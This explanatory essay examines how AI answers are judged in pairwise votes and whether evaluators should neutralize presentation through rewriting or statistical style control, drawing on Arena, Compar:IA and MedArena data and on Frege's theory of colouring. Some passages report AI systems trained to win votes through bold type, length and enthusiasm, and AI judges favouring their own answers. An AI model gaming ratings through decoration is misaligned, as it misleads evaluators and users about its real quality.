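# When presentation is part of an AI answer's quality and should not be neutralized

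## Why evaluators neutralize style, and what they may lose

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two AI answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The rater may be a paid annotator, a visitor to a public website or another AI model. Developers and researchers use these judgments to rank and train AI systems, so it matters what sways a rater.

Raters respond to both an answer's substance, meaning what it must get right for its task, and its presentation, which includes layout, order, length, wording, tone and voice. People often prefer the better-presented answer even when it is wrong, so some evaluators try to remove presentation from the comparison. In neutral rewriting, they reword both answers in one plain style before raters see them. In statistical style control, they leave the answers unchanged and subtract the estimated influence of measured style features from the votes.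 Both methods are commonly called normalization. Either can distort the comparison when some of the presentation is part of the substance, as when someone asks for a sonnet.

### From votes to rankings and rewards

On Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. Arena's *FAQ* names the method that turns the votes into a ranking: the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess. Each AI system gets one number, its strength β, and the chance that system A beats system B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

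```
P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B),   where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))
```

Two systems of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a system that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

A reward model applies the same idea to single answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and its developers adjust it until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than those they rejected. The developers then train an AI system to produce answers that score well. No person reads most of those answers, so whatever the reward model has learned from the raters, good or bad, directly affects the training.

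In *Beyond the Surface*, a paper on AI judges, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) express a judge's score for an answer as the answer's true quality plus the judge's bias toward it. Training can raise the score by increasing either one, and adding headings is usually easier than getting a hard question right. A rater who favors bold type misjudges a few close pairs, but a system trained on that rater's choices can put bold type in every answer.

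Developers have deliberately optimized for votes. In April 2025 Arena said, in a notice that Willison (2025) reproduces, that the experimental Llama 4 model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Rewarded style can also spread by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces repeated mentions of goblins and gremlins in its models' answers to a reward signal that favoured such creatures and was connected with a "Nerdy" personality setting. OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026 and removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still showed the habit. Later training can spread a style tic once it has been rewarded, OpenAI explained in a passage that Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes.

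Researchers still test reward models for this weakness. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of Arena votes in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the human voter chose the shorter one. A reward model that just favours longer, more formatted answers fails on those pairs.

### An early experiment with flawed answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted flaws in answers to see which ones raters would mark down. They took 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. There were six kinds of answer, each in a version of about 100 words and a version of about 50. One kind was correct. Three had factual errors: one minor, several minor or several major. The other two were factually correct but had the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English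 or the grammar mistakes of an intermediate one. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer on stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day.

Pairing every kind with every other, in both orders, produced 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji hired 377 crowd workers to judge them and had GPT-4 and Claude-1 act as AI judges. They also gave a sample of 200 to 20 "experts", people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which start at 1000 and in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds. A selection:

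| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

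The crowd rated a long answer with several major errors 55 points above a correct answer half its length. That lead means winning only about 58% of the time, and the ten-point lead over the answers with bad grammar is negligible. All twelve crowd ratings lie between 921 and 1091. Such small gaps suggest to me that the crowd workers mostly weren't checking facts, rather than that they strongly preferred polish. The experts reversed the order, and on their ratings the short correct answer would beat the long one with major errors about 69% of the time.

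The AI judges caught the major errors but let smaller ones pass. GPT-4 rated answers with several minor errors well above the short correct answers.

Two features of the design limit how far the result generalizes. A 50-word answer usually contains less than a 100-word one, so some of the penalty on short answers may have been fair. Wu and Aji also excluded coding and maths questions, which need expertise to judge, and role-play and writing questions, which they considered too subjective. That left general questions, where the case for treating presentation as part of the substance is weakest.

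Their remedy was to have accuracy, helpfulness and language judged separately. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 ranked short correct answers (1158) above those with several minor errors (993), but crowd workers still rated short answers with major errors almost the same as short correct ones.

The judges of 2023 are long out of date, but newer ones show the same tendency. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 504 conference papers in more and less confident wording. AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5, systematically favoured the more confident versions even though the science was the same.

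### Neutral rewriting, step by step

The input is a prompt and two answers, without the names of the systems that wrote them. A rewriter rewords each answer. This is usually an AI model, and it should be neither a contestant nor a judge. Chen and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair, took it off their panel of reference judges for that reason. (Their target styles were "attractive" and "humorous" rather than neutral, but the procedure is the same.)

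A workable instruction might ask the rewriter to put the answer in plain prose, keep every claim, number, step and qualification, and add or correct nothing. The ban on corrections is easy to forget, but without it a capable model may silently fix a mistake that the comparison needed to expose. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave their rewriter a shared set of rules listing what content had to stay unchanged, and also required it to preserve length and structure. A neutral rewrite that also removes lists or padding has to relax the rule on structure or length, which makes it easier to lose content.

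The evaluator then checks that the rewrite kept the content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared each rewrite with its original in overall meaning, technical vocabulary and factual consistency. The low-confidence rewrites contained about nine times as many hedges ("may", "appears to") as the originals, yet scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity in overall meaning. The factual-consistency score was more sensitive, at 0.895, and rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed hedges and their opposites from the texts. The difference between "helps" and "may help" can be crucial in a medical answer, so a high similarity score is not enough to show that the content is intact.

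Human raters and software tests can check more firmly whether restyling an answer has changed its quality. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, replaced two words in an answer with synonyms and had human raters confirm on 500 examples that quality had stayed the same. For code, they ran the restyled program on the original's test cases.

In the last step, raters compare the rewritten pair instead of the original, ideally in both orders. Mahbub and Feng discarded any verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the answers.

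Medical researchers also neutralize style when human raters score the answers. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared seven AI models with five early-career cardiologists on twelve simulated emergencies. A cardiologist removed formatting, disclaimers and conversational filler from the AI answers to match the physicians' style, without changing the clinical content. Thirty experienced cardiologists then scored all the answers without knowing that any came from an AI. Cicek and colleagues concede that the editing may have altered emphasis or tone. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* used a more cautious design, in which the first author made font, spacing and heading style uniform but kept each model's wording, lists and paragraphs.

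Even a successful rewrite does not make a judge impartial. Chen and colleagues measured how much AI judges overrated their own answers, and for one small model the excess fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points after rewriting. But when Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers sounded like the judge, its preference for its own wrong answers grew. They attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agreed with once the styles matched.

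### Statistical style control

The other method leaves the text untouched and works on the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, first posted as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) by the research group behind the site, added style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

```
P(Y_i = 1) = σ(X_i · β + Z_i · γ)
```

- *i* numbers the comparisons, and Y_i is 1 if the left-hand answer wins and 0 if it does not.
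- X_i has one entry per AI system: +1 for the system on the left, −1 for the system on the right and 0 for all others. X_i · β is therefore the gap in strength from the simpler formula.
- β is the list of strengths, one per system.
- Z_i has one entry per style feature and records how the left answer differs from the right on that feature.
- γ is the list of style coefficients, the estimated pull of each feature on the vote.
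- σ is the same function as before, which turns any number into a probability.

A logistic regression estimates β and γ together from all the votes. The ranking then uses β alone.

Arena's original features were the answer's length in tokens (words or fragments of words) and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, Arena divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then rescales the result. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens therefore count as nearly equal in length, while the difference between 40 and 20 tokens counts as large.

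Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. The influence the method assigns to a feature therefore depends on which other features are included. The adjustment moved some systems substantially in the ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

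Li and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their analysis is that it is observational, and length may correlate with quality. They give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. If voters reward those steps, the regression can attribute the gain to length and rate the system that wrote them too low.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes style control as a way to find out what people would prefer if every system had the same style. This makes sense for bold type, but much less for a poem, because changing a poem's style makes it a different poem.

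According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site added a term in May 2026 to cancel an advantage that the left-hand answer had in some votes. Position has no bearing on an answer's quality, so this correction loses nothing of value, but correcting for length may, because length can affect quality. Earlier, in August 2025, Arena had returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

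### Decoration and a letter of condolence

Evaluators can safely remove some kinds of presentation but not others, depending on what the presentation does. Constitutive presentation is necessary for the answer to be what was requested, as metre is for a sonnet. Useful presentation helps the recipient understand, check or act on the answer, as numbered steps can in a repair guide. Approval-only presentation raises ratings without helping the recipient. The same feature can change class from one task to another, so evaluators need tests based on the task and the recipient as well as the votes.

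Tone is a good example of how hard it is to tell from votes why people prefer an answer. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension of the method to emojis and tone, neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Flattery may explain some of this preference, and some may be because the friendlier answers were better, a possibility Arena also leaves open.

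Suppose someone asks for the longest river in France. One answer reads, "Great question! 🌊 The longest river in France is the majestic **Seine**, flowing for about 780 kilometres!" The other reads, "Loire, roughly 1,000 km." A neutral rewrite turns the first into "The longest river in France is the Seine, at about 780 km" and the second into "The longest river in France is the Loire, at about 1,000 km." The person who asked loses nothing when the compliment, emoji and bold type are removed, and the rater can now choose the second answer, which is correct, on the facts alone.

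Now suppose someone asks for a short letter to a colleague whose father has died, and supplies a few details. One system writes:

> Dear Marta, I was so sorry to hear about your father. I only met him once, at the summer party, when he taught my son to whistle through a blade of grass. He still does it, all over the house. Please don't give the Lisbon report a thought; Tom and I have it. I'll ring on Sunday, and it's fine if you don't feel like picking up.

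The other writes:

> Dear Marta, Please accept my condolences on the death of your father, whom I met at the summer party. He taught my son to whistle with grass, which my son still does at home. Tom and I will complete the Lisbon report. I will telephone on Sunday. You are not obliged to answer.

Neutral rewriting turns both letters into nearly the same text: the sender regrets the death of Marta's father; the sender met him at a summer party, where he taught the sender's son to whistle with grass; the son still does this at home; the sender and Tom will finish the report; the sender will phone on Sunday, and Marta need not answer. Both rewrites keep every fact, so they pass the content check. A rater comparing them can only call a tie, although most people would know at once which original letter they would rather send.

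## Why votes alone cannot tell quality from bias

Statistical style control removes the part of the votes that correlates with the measured style features. This improves the ranking only if voters favored those features for bad reasons, and the vote data don't include voters' reasons.

Medical statistics has the same problem. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. If an analyst compares patients on and off the drug and adjusts for their blood pressure during treatment, the drug will look nearly useless, because the adjustment removes the route by which it works. Blood pressure is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. Age would be a *confounder* if older patients were less likely to get the drug and more likely to have a stroke. It would then distort the comparison, and the analyst would be right to adjust for it.

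Evaluators of AI answers use "confounder" more loosely, for anything that sways votes independently of quality. Arena found a clear case after it began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Models had an advantage if they came from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Sharing an organization doesn't make their answers better, so Arena added a term to cancel the advantage.

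Layout is harder to classify. Suppose someone asks how to replace a light switch. Model A, which knows the job better, puts the warning to turn off the power at the top, in bold. Model B mentions it in the fourth sentence. The bold type helps the reader see A's warning in time, so subtracting its influence removes part of what A did well. If A instead puts every third phrase in bold and voters find that impressive, the subtraction removes only a bias. The regression has the same input in both cases, a count of bold elements and a vote.

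Li and colleagues concede that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". They chose length, headers, bold type and lists before fitting the model, and the fit could not have shown that one of the four was a mediator rather than a confounder.

### A lead of 87 points

Suppose model A leads model B by 0.5 in log-odds, the unit of the strengths β. A then wins 62% of votes. One unit is worth 400 / ln(10), or about 174 rating points, so the lead is 87 points. A's answers also have more layout than B's, by one standard deviation on average, and the regression estimates the pull of layout at 0.3 per standard deviation:

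```
lead in the raw votes         0.5          62% of votes   87 points
part that tracks layout       0.3 × 1 = 0.3
lead after style control      0.2          55% of votes   35 points
```

The lead A deserves depends on what the layout did for readers, which appears nowhere in this calculation:

| What the layout did | Deserved lead | Share of votes | Rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of its pull came from helping readers | 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
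| A third came from helping, the rest from decoration | 0.3 | 57% | 52 |
| All of it came from decoration | 0.2 | 55% | 35 |

In all three cases, the score is 87 points in the raw ranking and 35 in the controlled ranking. With ten times as many votes, we could estimate the 0.3 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell how much of it comes from presentation that helps the reader and how much from decoration.

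Layout, like length, can correlate with quality without having any effect of its own. A model may use more headings when it has a lot of correct material on a question, so voters who care only about the material will still seem to like headings. The strengths β account for a model's consistent habits, but not for this variation between its answers.

### The French votes

The most thorough attempt to separate these influences uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and ranked 116 models. They reconstructed the text each user could see when voting, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards and later text can't have influenced the vote.

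They measured formatting and length, as Arena had, and added several properties of the language. The most important of these is vocabulary variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. They calculated it in a 50-token window that moves through the answer, because the plain ratio falls as a text gets longer and common words recur.

The table shows the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation difference between the two answers. An 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 52.6%.

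| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column uses only the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. On those same votes, the figure for bold was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language, so the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop to 11.0%.

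Every formatting coefficient shrinks when the model includes the other formatting features, and most shrink further when it includes length and language, because answers with bold type also tend to have lists and headers and to be longer. Bold type and vocabulary variety were the most robust predictors. Even those two results don't establish effects, since varied vocabulary may just reflect specific, technical content, which voters have good reason to like. The coefficients also don't show that French voters care less about length than Arena's do, because Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences instead of Arena's relative ones, which puts the coefficients on different scales.

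Extra length seems to be more than padding. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among answers that were already long. This is roughly what we would expect if extra words first supply missing content and later mostly repeat it, but voters could also simply like longer answers, with that preference weakening as length increases.

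Bold type mattered much less in longer conversations. With all features in the model, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user voted after a single exchange, and 3.1% after two or more. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Drawing on research about visual cues in learning, Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type guides voters who have little else to go on, and counts for less once they have seen how each model handles instructions and corrections. The drop does not establish whether bold type is a superficial attraction or a useful guide to an unfamiliar answer, because either would matter less as the answer became familiar. Users also decide for themselves whether to continue, so the longer conversations may involve different people and tasks.

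### Large moves in the ranking

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose 43. Yet adding length and language to the formatting features raised the share of votes the regression classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Presumably many of the models have such similar ratings that a small correction changes their rank by many places.

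The live leaderboard, which uses different data and adjustments, shows even more striking moves. On 27 July 2026, switching on style control took GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Someone who already believed GPT-5.3 was the better model will find the adjusted ranking more convincing. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that such a belief comes from other evaluations and can't validate the adjustment. The adjustment also left Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

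They also looked for internal evidence and found that models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60) and lost more rating points after control (a correlation of −0.98 between formatting and the change in rating). The first correlation would appear whether formatting itself attracted votes or stronger models organized their answers better. The second shows only that the control worked as designed.

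### The same feature in different tasks

For a rough breakdown by task, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the opening prompts by keyword. These figures come from models with formatting features only. An asterisk marks those whose 95% interval excludes zero:

| Task | Votes | Bold | Code blocks | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% | +0.9% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* | +11.5%* |
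| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* | +0.6% |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +6.4% | −2.1% |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.8%* | +13.1%* |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% | +5.7% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% | −0.2% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* | +5.5% |
| Maths | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% | +7.2% |

Answers with code blocks tend to win in programming and lose in writing. Across all tasks, these opposite tendencies nearly cancel, which probably explains why the overall figure for code blocks was close to zero. An evaluator who saw only that figure might conclude that voters don't notice code blocks.

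Pooling also makes the correction wrong for individual tasks. A single coefficient for bold subtracts the same amount from translations, where bold had no detectable link to votes, as from advice, where it was associated with 39% higher odds of winning. A model that uses bold in its translations is therefore penalized for something that brought it no detectable advantage.

The breakdown is only suggestive. Nobody had checked the keyword rules against these data, and about a third of the prompts matched none of them. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of estimates. There were 45, including those for headers and lists, so about two of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. The contrast between code and prose is believable mainly because it makes sense that a programmer would want to copy the code and that a grey box wouldn't be useful in a letter.

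### Why outside benchmarks don't settle it

Zilinskas and colleagues compared raw and style-controlled rankings with seven benchmarks that involve no voting, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Style control lowered agreement with the broadest of these, the Epoch Capabilities Index, although one might expect it to raise agreement if it removes bias. Across the 38 models they could match, the correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 for the ranking controlled for formatting, and 0.635 for the ranking controlled for all features.

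Controlling for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks. This is weak evidence for the raw ranking, because the uncertainty interval for each difference included zero. Six of the benchmarks had between 10 and 32 matching models. Many of the same models also recur across benchmarks, so seven results in the same direction are much weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508, the models that moved most on the live leaderboard, was among those matched with the Epoch index.

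By contrast, controlling for formatting slightly raised agreement with four of Arena's rankings, two raw and two style-controlled, but every interval again included zero. Arena's rankings also come from votes, so they may share any bias in the French rankings.

Even a clear result would have answered a narrower question, because a maths benchmark marks only the final answer, not whether a person could follow the working. If the controlled ranking had matched the benchmark better, control might have removed decoration, or it might have removed help to readers that the benchmark doesn't measure.

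The study's other limits matter less for this question, but they restrict how far its figures apply. The votes come from one site whose users chose to take part. The data don't identify users, so the researchers couldn't tell how many votes came from the same people, and the intervals may be too narrow. The effect of bold type on votes could be measured only by an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

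### How platforms have chosen

Platforms have had to choose which features to control for without such evidence. Compar:IA applies style control by default and describes it as removing the influence of length and formatting. It does not control for vocabulary variety, although that was more strongly associated with votes than either bold text or length.

*SEAL Showdown* (2025) goes further. This ranking, from the training data and evaluation company Scale AI, adjusts for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load, which the report calls "confounding factors". Users gain nothing from waiting itself, yet slower answers won more often, and Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason at length before answering are also slower, and in head-to-head comparisons of Claude models the extra reasoning did help on difficult prompts.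 Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th, and part of that drop may be a penalty for reasoning that improved its answers.

Arena controls for style in ordinary chat but not in search, where models look things up on the web and cite what they find. When Arena dropped the control for search in August 2025, it said it would study how style works there, and its changelog up to late October 2026 lists no reversal. In search, Arena still corrects for models being from the same organization as the earlier turns, which plainly has nothing to do with quality, but it leaves alone the influences it doesn't yet understand.

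The changelog gives no figures for the decision, but Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had analyzed about 12,000 search votes in *Search Arena*, published two months earlier. Longer answers won more often, but the effect was weaker for simple factual questions (a coefficient of 0.156, compared with 0.334 overall). So a single length correction for all search prompts would penalize some answers too much and others too little.

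Citations are part of an answer's presentation, and a good one is useful because it lets the reader check a claim. Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model compare the claims in about 800 conversations with the pages cited for them. Citations that supported their claims were associated with winning votes, with a coefficient of 0.29. Irrelevant citations had nearly the same association, at 0.27, presumably because few voters opened the links.

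A control for the number of citations would subtract the influence of both supporting and irrelevant citations. It would also change the ranking considerably. When Arena tried it on its first 7,000 search votes, several models that had ranked differently ended up tied. An evaluator could instead subtract only the influence of irrelevant citations, but that requires knowing which citations are irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues learned this by reading the cited pages, not from the votes.

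### When the voters are clinicians

Expert voters might be less swayed by layout. MedArena is an arena open only to clinicians, who ask their own medical questions. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report 1,571 votes on 12 models, collected by November 2025. Their main ranking did not control for style, but they ran style control as a check. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.96, so they concluded that style did not drive the ranking.

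Style did matter to the clinicians, though. Bold type had a coefficient of +0.631, so an increase of one standard deviation went with nearly double the odds of winning. Lists had a coefficient of −0.399, so more of them went with lower odds. Bold and lists often occur together, and a regression on a small sample can exaggerate opposite effects in such a pair, so both figures should be treated as approximate. The preferred answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804), but neither length nor the presence of citations was significant once the other features were in the model.

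The reasons that some clinicians typed in are more informative than the coefficients, although only 153 were given, for about a tenth of the votes. Roughly a third of them concerned depth and detail, and a fifth concerned accuracy. But for requests about communicating with patients, 60% concerned presentation and clarity. One clinician chose an answer for being "presented in a more patient-friendly manner". When a doctor asks for help explaining migraine to a patient, clarity is part of the request, so a control that removed its influence would remove much of what the doctor was judging.

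### The incentive to decorate

One argument for style control doesn't depend on proving that voters are biased. If bold type wins votes, developers will train their models to use it everywhere, even where it doesn't help, and the ranking will partly measure who did this most thoroughly.

In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that presented its answers very differently from the version it released to the public. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared the two versions' answers. They had an AI model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and scored the results from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference between the versions. The Arena version's answer was wordier (0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95) in nearly every pair.

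In 10,000 Arena conversations from 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that the traits most closely tied to winning votes were structured formatting (0.17) and wordiness (0.16), ahead of factual correctness (0.11). The true gap may be smaller, because an AI judge identified these traits, and it can recognize a heading more reliably than a false statement.

Style control reduces the reward for this kind of training. If a developer gains votes by adding bold type to every answer, the regression removes roughly the same amount. But it applies the same adjustment to every developer, so one who taught a model to put safety warnings where people will see them would also get less credit. Style control also covers only the listed features, so it can push developers towards others, such as a warmer tone or a more varied vocabulary.

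Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, with the adjustments fixed in advance and a plain statement of what they remove. Readers can then see from the gap between a model's two positions how much its rank depends on the treatment of style. GPT-5.3's two ranks, 47th and 1st, are more informative together than either is alone. Publishing both rankings is the better policy for a public leaderboard, since there is no good reason to treat either as the correct one. It doesn't entirely remove the incentive to target a single ranking, because most people will look at whichever appears first, and developers will compete for that one. A site may therefore sensibly put the adjusted ranking first for ordinary chat, where much of the formatting is easy to add.

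Publishing both does not help a developer train a reward model, which has to give each answer a single score. The developer must decide whether a heading or a warm opening should raise that score, and needs something other than votes to make that decision.

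## Four questions that separate style from substance

A developer deciding whether a heading should raise an answer's score could start by defining style as whatever can change while the meaning stays the same. Researchers who build programs to restyle text use a similar definition. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introduction to their field, defines the task as controlling attributes such as politeness or formality "while preserving the style-independent content". If that definition were right, any rewrite that kept the meaning would remove only style, and normalization would need no further defence.

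Everything then depends on what counts as the same meaning. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave a precise answer more than a century ago.

### Frege on dogs and curs

In a 1906 text excerpted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege says that two sentences express the same *thought* if anyone who recognizes either one as true must immediately recognize the other as true. The thought is the part of a sentence's content that a person can accept as true or reject as false. Frege calls the rest of the content the *colouring* of the thought, and English-speaking philosophers often call it tone.

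"This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night" express the same thought, but "cur" also conveys contempt. Sander (2019) collects this and other examples in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*. Replacing "and" with "but" adds a hint of contrast without changing the thought. "Alfred has still not come" hints that someone expects Alfred, but Frege held that the sentence is not false if nobody does (Sterrett, 2004, *How Many Thoughts Can Fit in the Form of a Proposition?*).

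Adapted to AI answers, the criterion is that two answers differ only in style if anyone who accepts every statement in one must immediately accept every statement in the other. This works well for the question about the longest river in France, where the compliment and the emoji are style and "Seine" is a factual error. It works badly for the letters to Marta because they make nearly the same statements.

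Frege suggested something like neutral rewriting in a 1906 letter that Sterrett quotes. He imagined choosing one standard sentence for each group of equivalent ones, from which readers could move to whichever version they liked best. But he was proposing this for logic. He compared logical notation to a microscope, which is built for one purpose and useless for looking at a landscape, and wrote in a passage quoted by Sander that "what is essential depends on one's purpose". Features of a sentence that a logician can ignore may matter to someone who cares about the beauty of language.

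### Three changes that keep every claim

Suppose someone asks why n² + n is even for every whole number n:

1. n² + n = n(n + 1).
2. One of the numbers n and n + 1 is even, because they are consecutive.
3. A product with an even factor is even.
4. n² + n is even, by steps 1, 2 and 3.

If the steps are put in the order 3, 4, 2, 1 but keep their numbers, every claim and reference remains, so the two versions express the same thoughts. The reader hardly notices the change with four lines, but with sixty they would spend much of their time looking for steps such as 41.

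Larkin and Simon (1987) name this difference in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* only if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from either one is also quick and easy from the other. Larkin and Simon were comparing diagrams with text, but their explanation also covers the scrambled proof. The statements needed for one inference may lie far apart in a plain sequence of sentences, and finding them takes longer as the text grows.

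Frege's "straightaway" raises the same difficulty. Sander (2016), in *Freges Kriterien der Sinngleichheit*, finds two tests of sameness of sense in Frege's writings, one psychological and one purely logical, and argues that the logical test was the official one. The time a reader needs to see that two versions agree is irrelevant to that test, but it may be the main difference between two explanations that an evaluator is comparing.

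A warning can also lose its value if it comes too late. If instructions for relighting an old gas heater end with "If you smell gas, don't light anything," someone who follows them line by line will strike the match before reading the warning. Moving it to the top could save the reader's life, even though the content stays the same.

The order of information matters, but the best order depends on the task, so warnings don't always belong at the top. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a review of the research, reports that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space, but that studies conflict on whether to put them before the instructions or among them. *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates* describes an experiment with instructions for fictional medicines in which people preferred to read how to take the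 medicine first and the warnings afterwards. People who read the items in a scrambled order remembered significantly less.

Position can also convey meaning. In *Refining Prescription Warning Labels Using Patient Feedback*, an interview study with 21 patients, one patient thought a warning on the side of the bottle was about something that was "not going to kill you". This is a hint in Frege's sense, and a rewriter that moves the warning can change the hint even if the wording stays the same.

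The last case is a poem and its paraphrase. Robert Burns wrote, "O my Luve is like a red, red rose / That's newly sprung in June." A paraphrase might be "The person I love resembles a red rose that opened this month." Anyone who accepts one must accept the other, but the paraphrase is no substitute for the poem. In *Sense and Reference*, a translation of his 1892 essay, Frege (1948) includes the "coloring and shading" of poetry among the differences that a proper translation may introduce. But he also says that while we enjoy an epic as art, we don't care whether its names refer to anyone real, and that asking about truth would replace the enjoyment with scientific investigation. This is a good reason not to judge a poem by a test based on truth.

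The criterion has the opposite problem with some changes that researchers have called stylistic. Turning a favourable review into a hostile one is a standard exercise in text style transfer. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) points out that this changes the meaning but keeps most of the details, and that rewriting expert prose for lay readers can lose detail even when it keeps the meaning. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, finds no stable definition of style in the field.

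So a neutral rewrite has to preserve meaning, but that isn't enough.

### Four better questions

A designer can decide most cases by asking four questions about a feature, in this order:

1. Did the request ask for this form, openly or by its genre?
2. Does the form change what the recipient can understand, check or do?
3. Would the recipient still value it after learning how it affected their judgment?
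4. Can a bad answer acquire it as cheaply as a good one?

Asking the questions in this order saves work. Reading a prompt takes less effort than testing readers, and a form the user asked for needs no further justification. The question about cost comes last because it mainly affects how to give credit for a feature, not whether the feature has value.

### What the request asked for

The person who makes a request decides what would fulfil it. If they ask for a table, an accurate paragraph doesn't do that. Requirements implied by a genre can be just as binding. Someone who asks for a limerick expects it to rhyme, even if they don't say so.

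Almost any habit can pass for a genre convention. Scientific papers, for example, tend to sound assured. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues combined confident wording with native-sounding English, five AI reviewers significantly preferred the result to a hesitant, non-native version of the same paper, by ratios of up to 9.1 to 1. Someone could defend those reviewers by saying that the genre requires assured, fluent English.

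A stricter test is whether the person who asked would send the answer back if it didn't follow the convention. An editor would return an experimental paper that didn't describe its methods, but has no good reason to return one for saying "may" where the evidence is weak. A convention that fails this test may still be useful, so the designer should go on to the next question.

People also ask for forms that could harm them. Suppose someone writes, "Tell me in one confident sentence whether I can take these two drugs together." The answer should get credit for being one sentence long. But if the truth is "probably not", a flat "yes" is false, and the request for confidence doesn't excuse it. An answer should also get no extra credit for going beyond the requested form, since someone who asked for three bullet points gains nothing from five.

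### What the recipient can do with it

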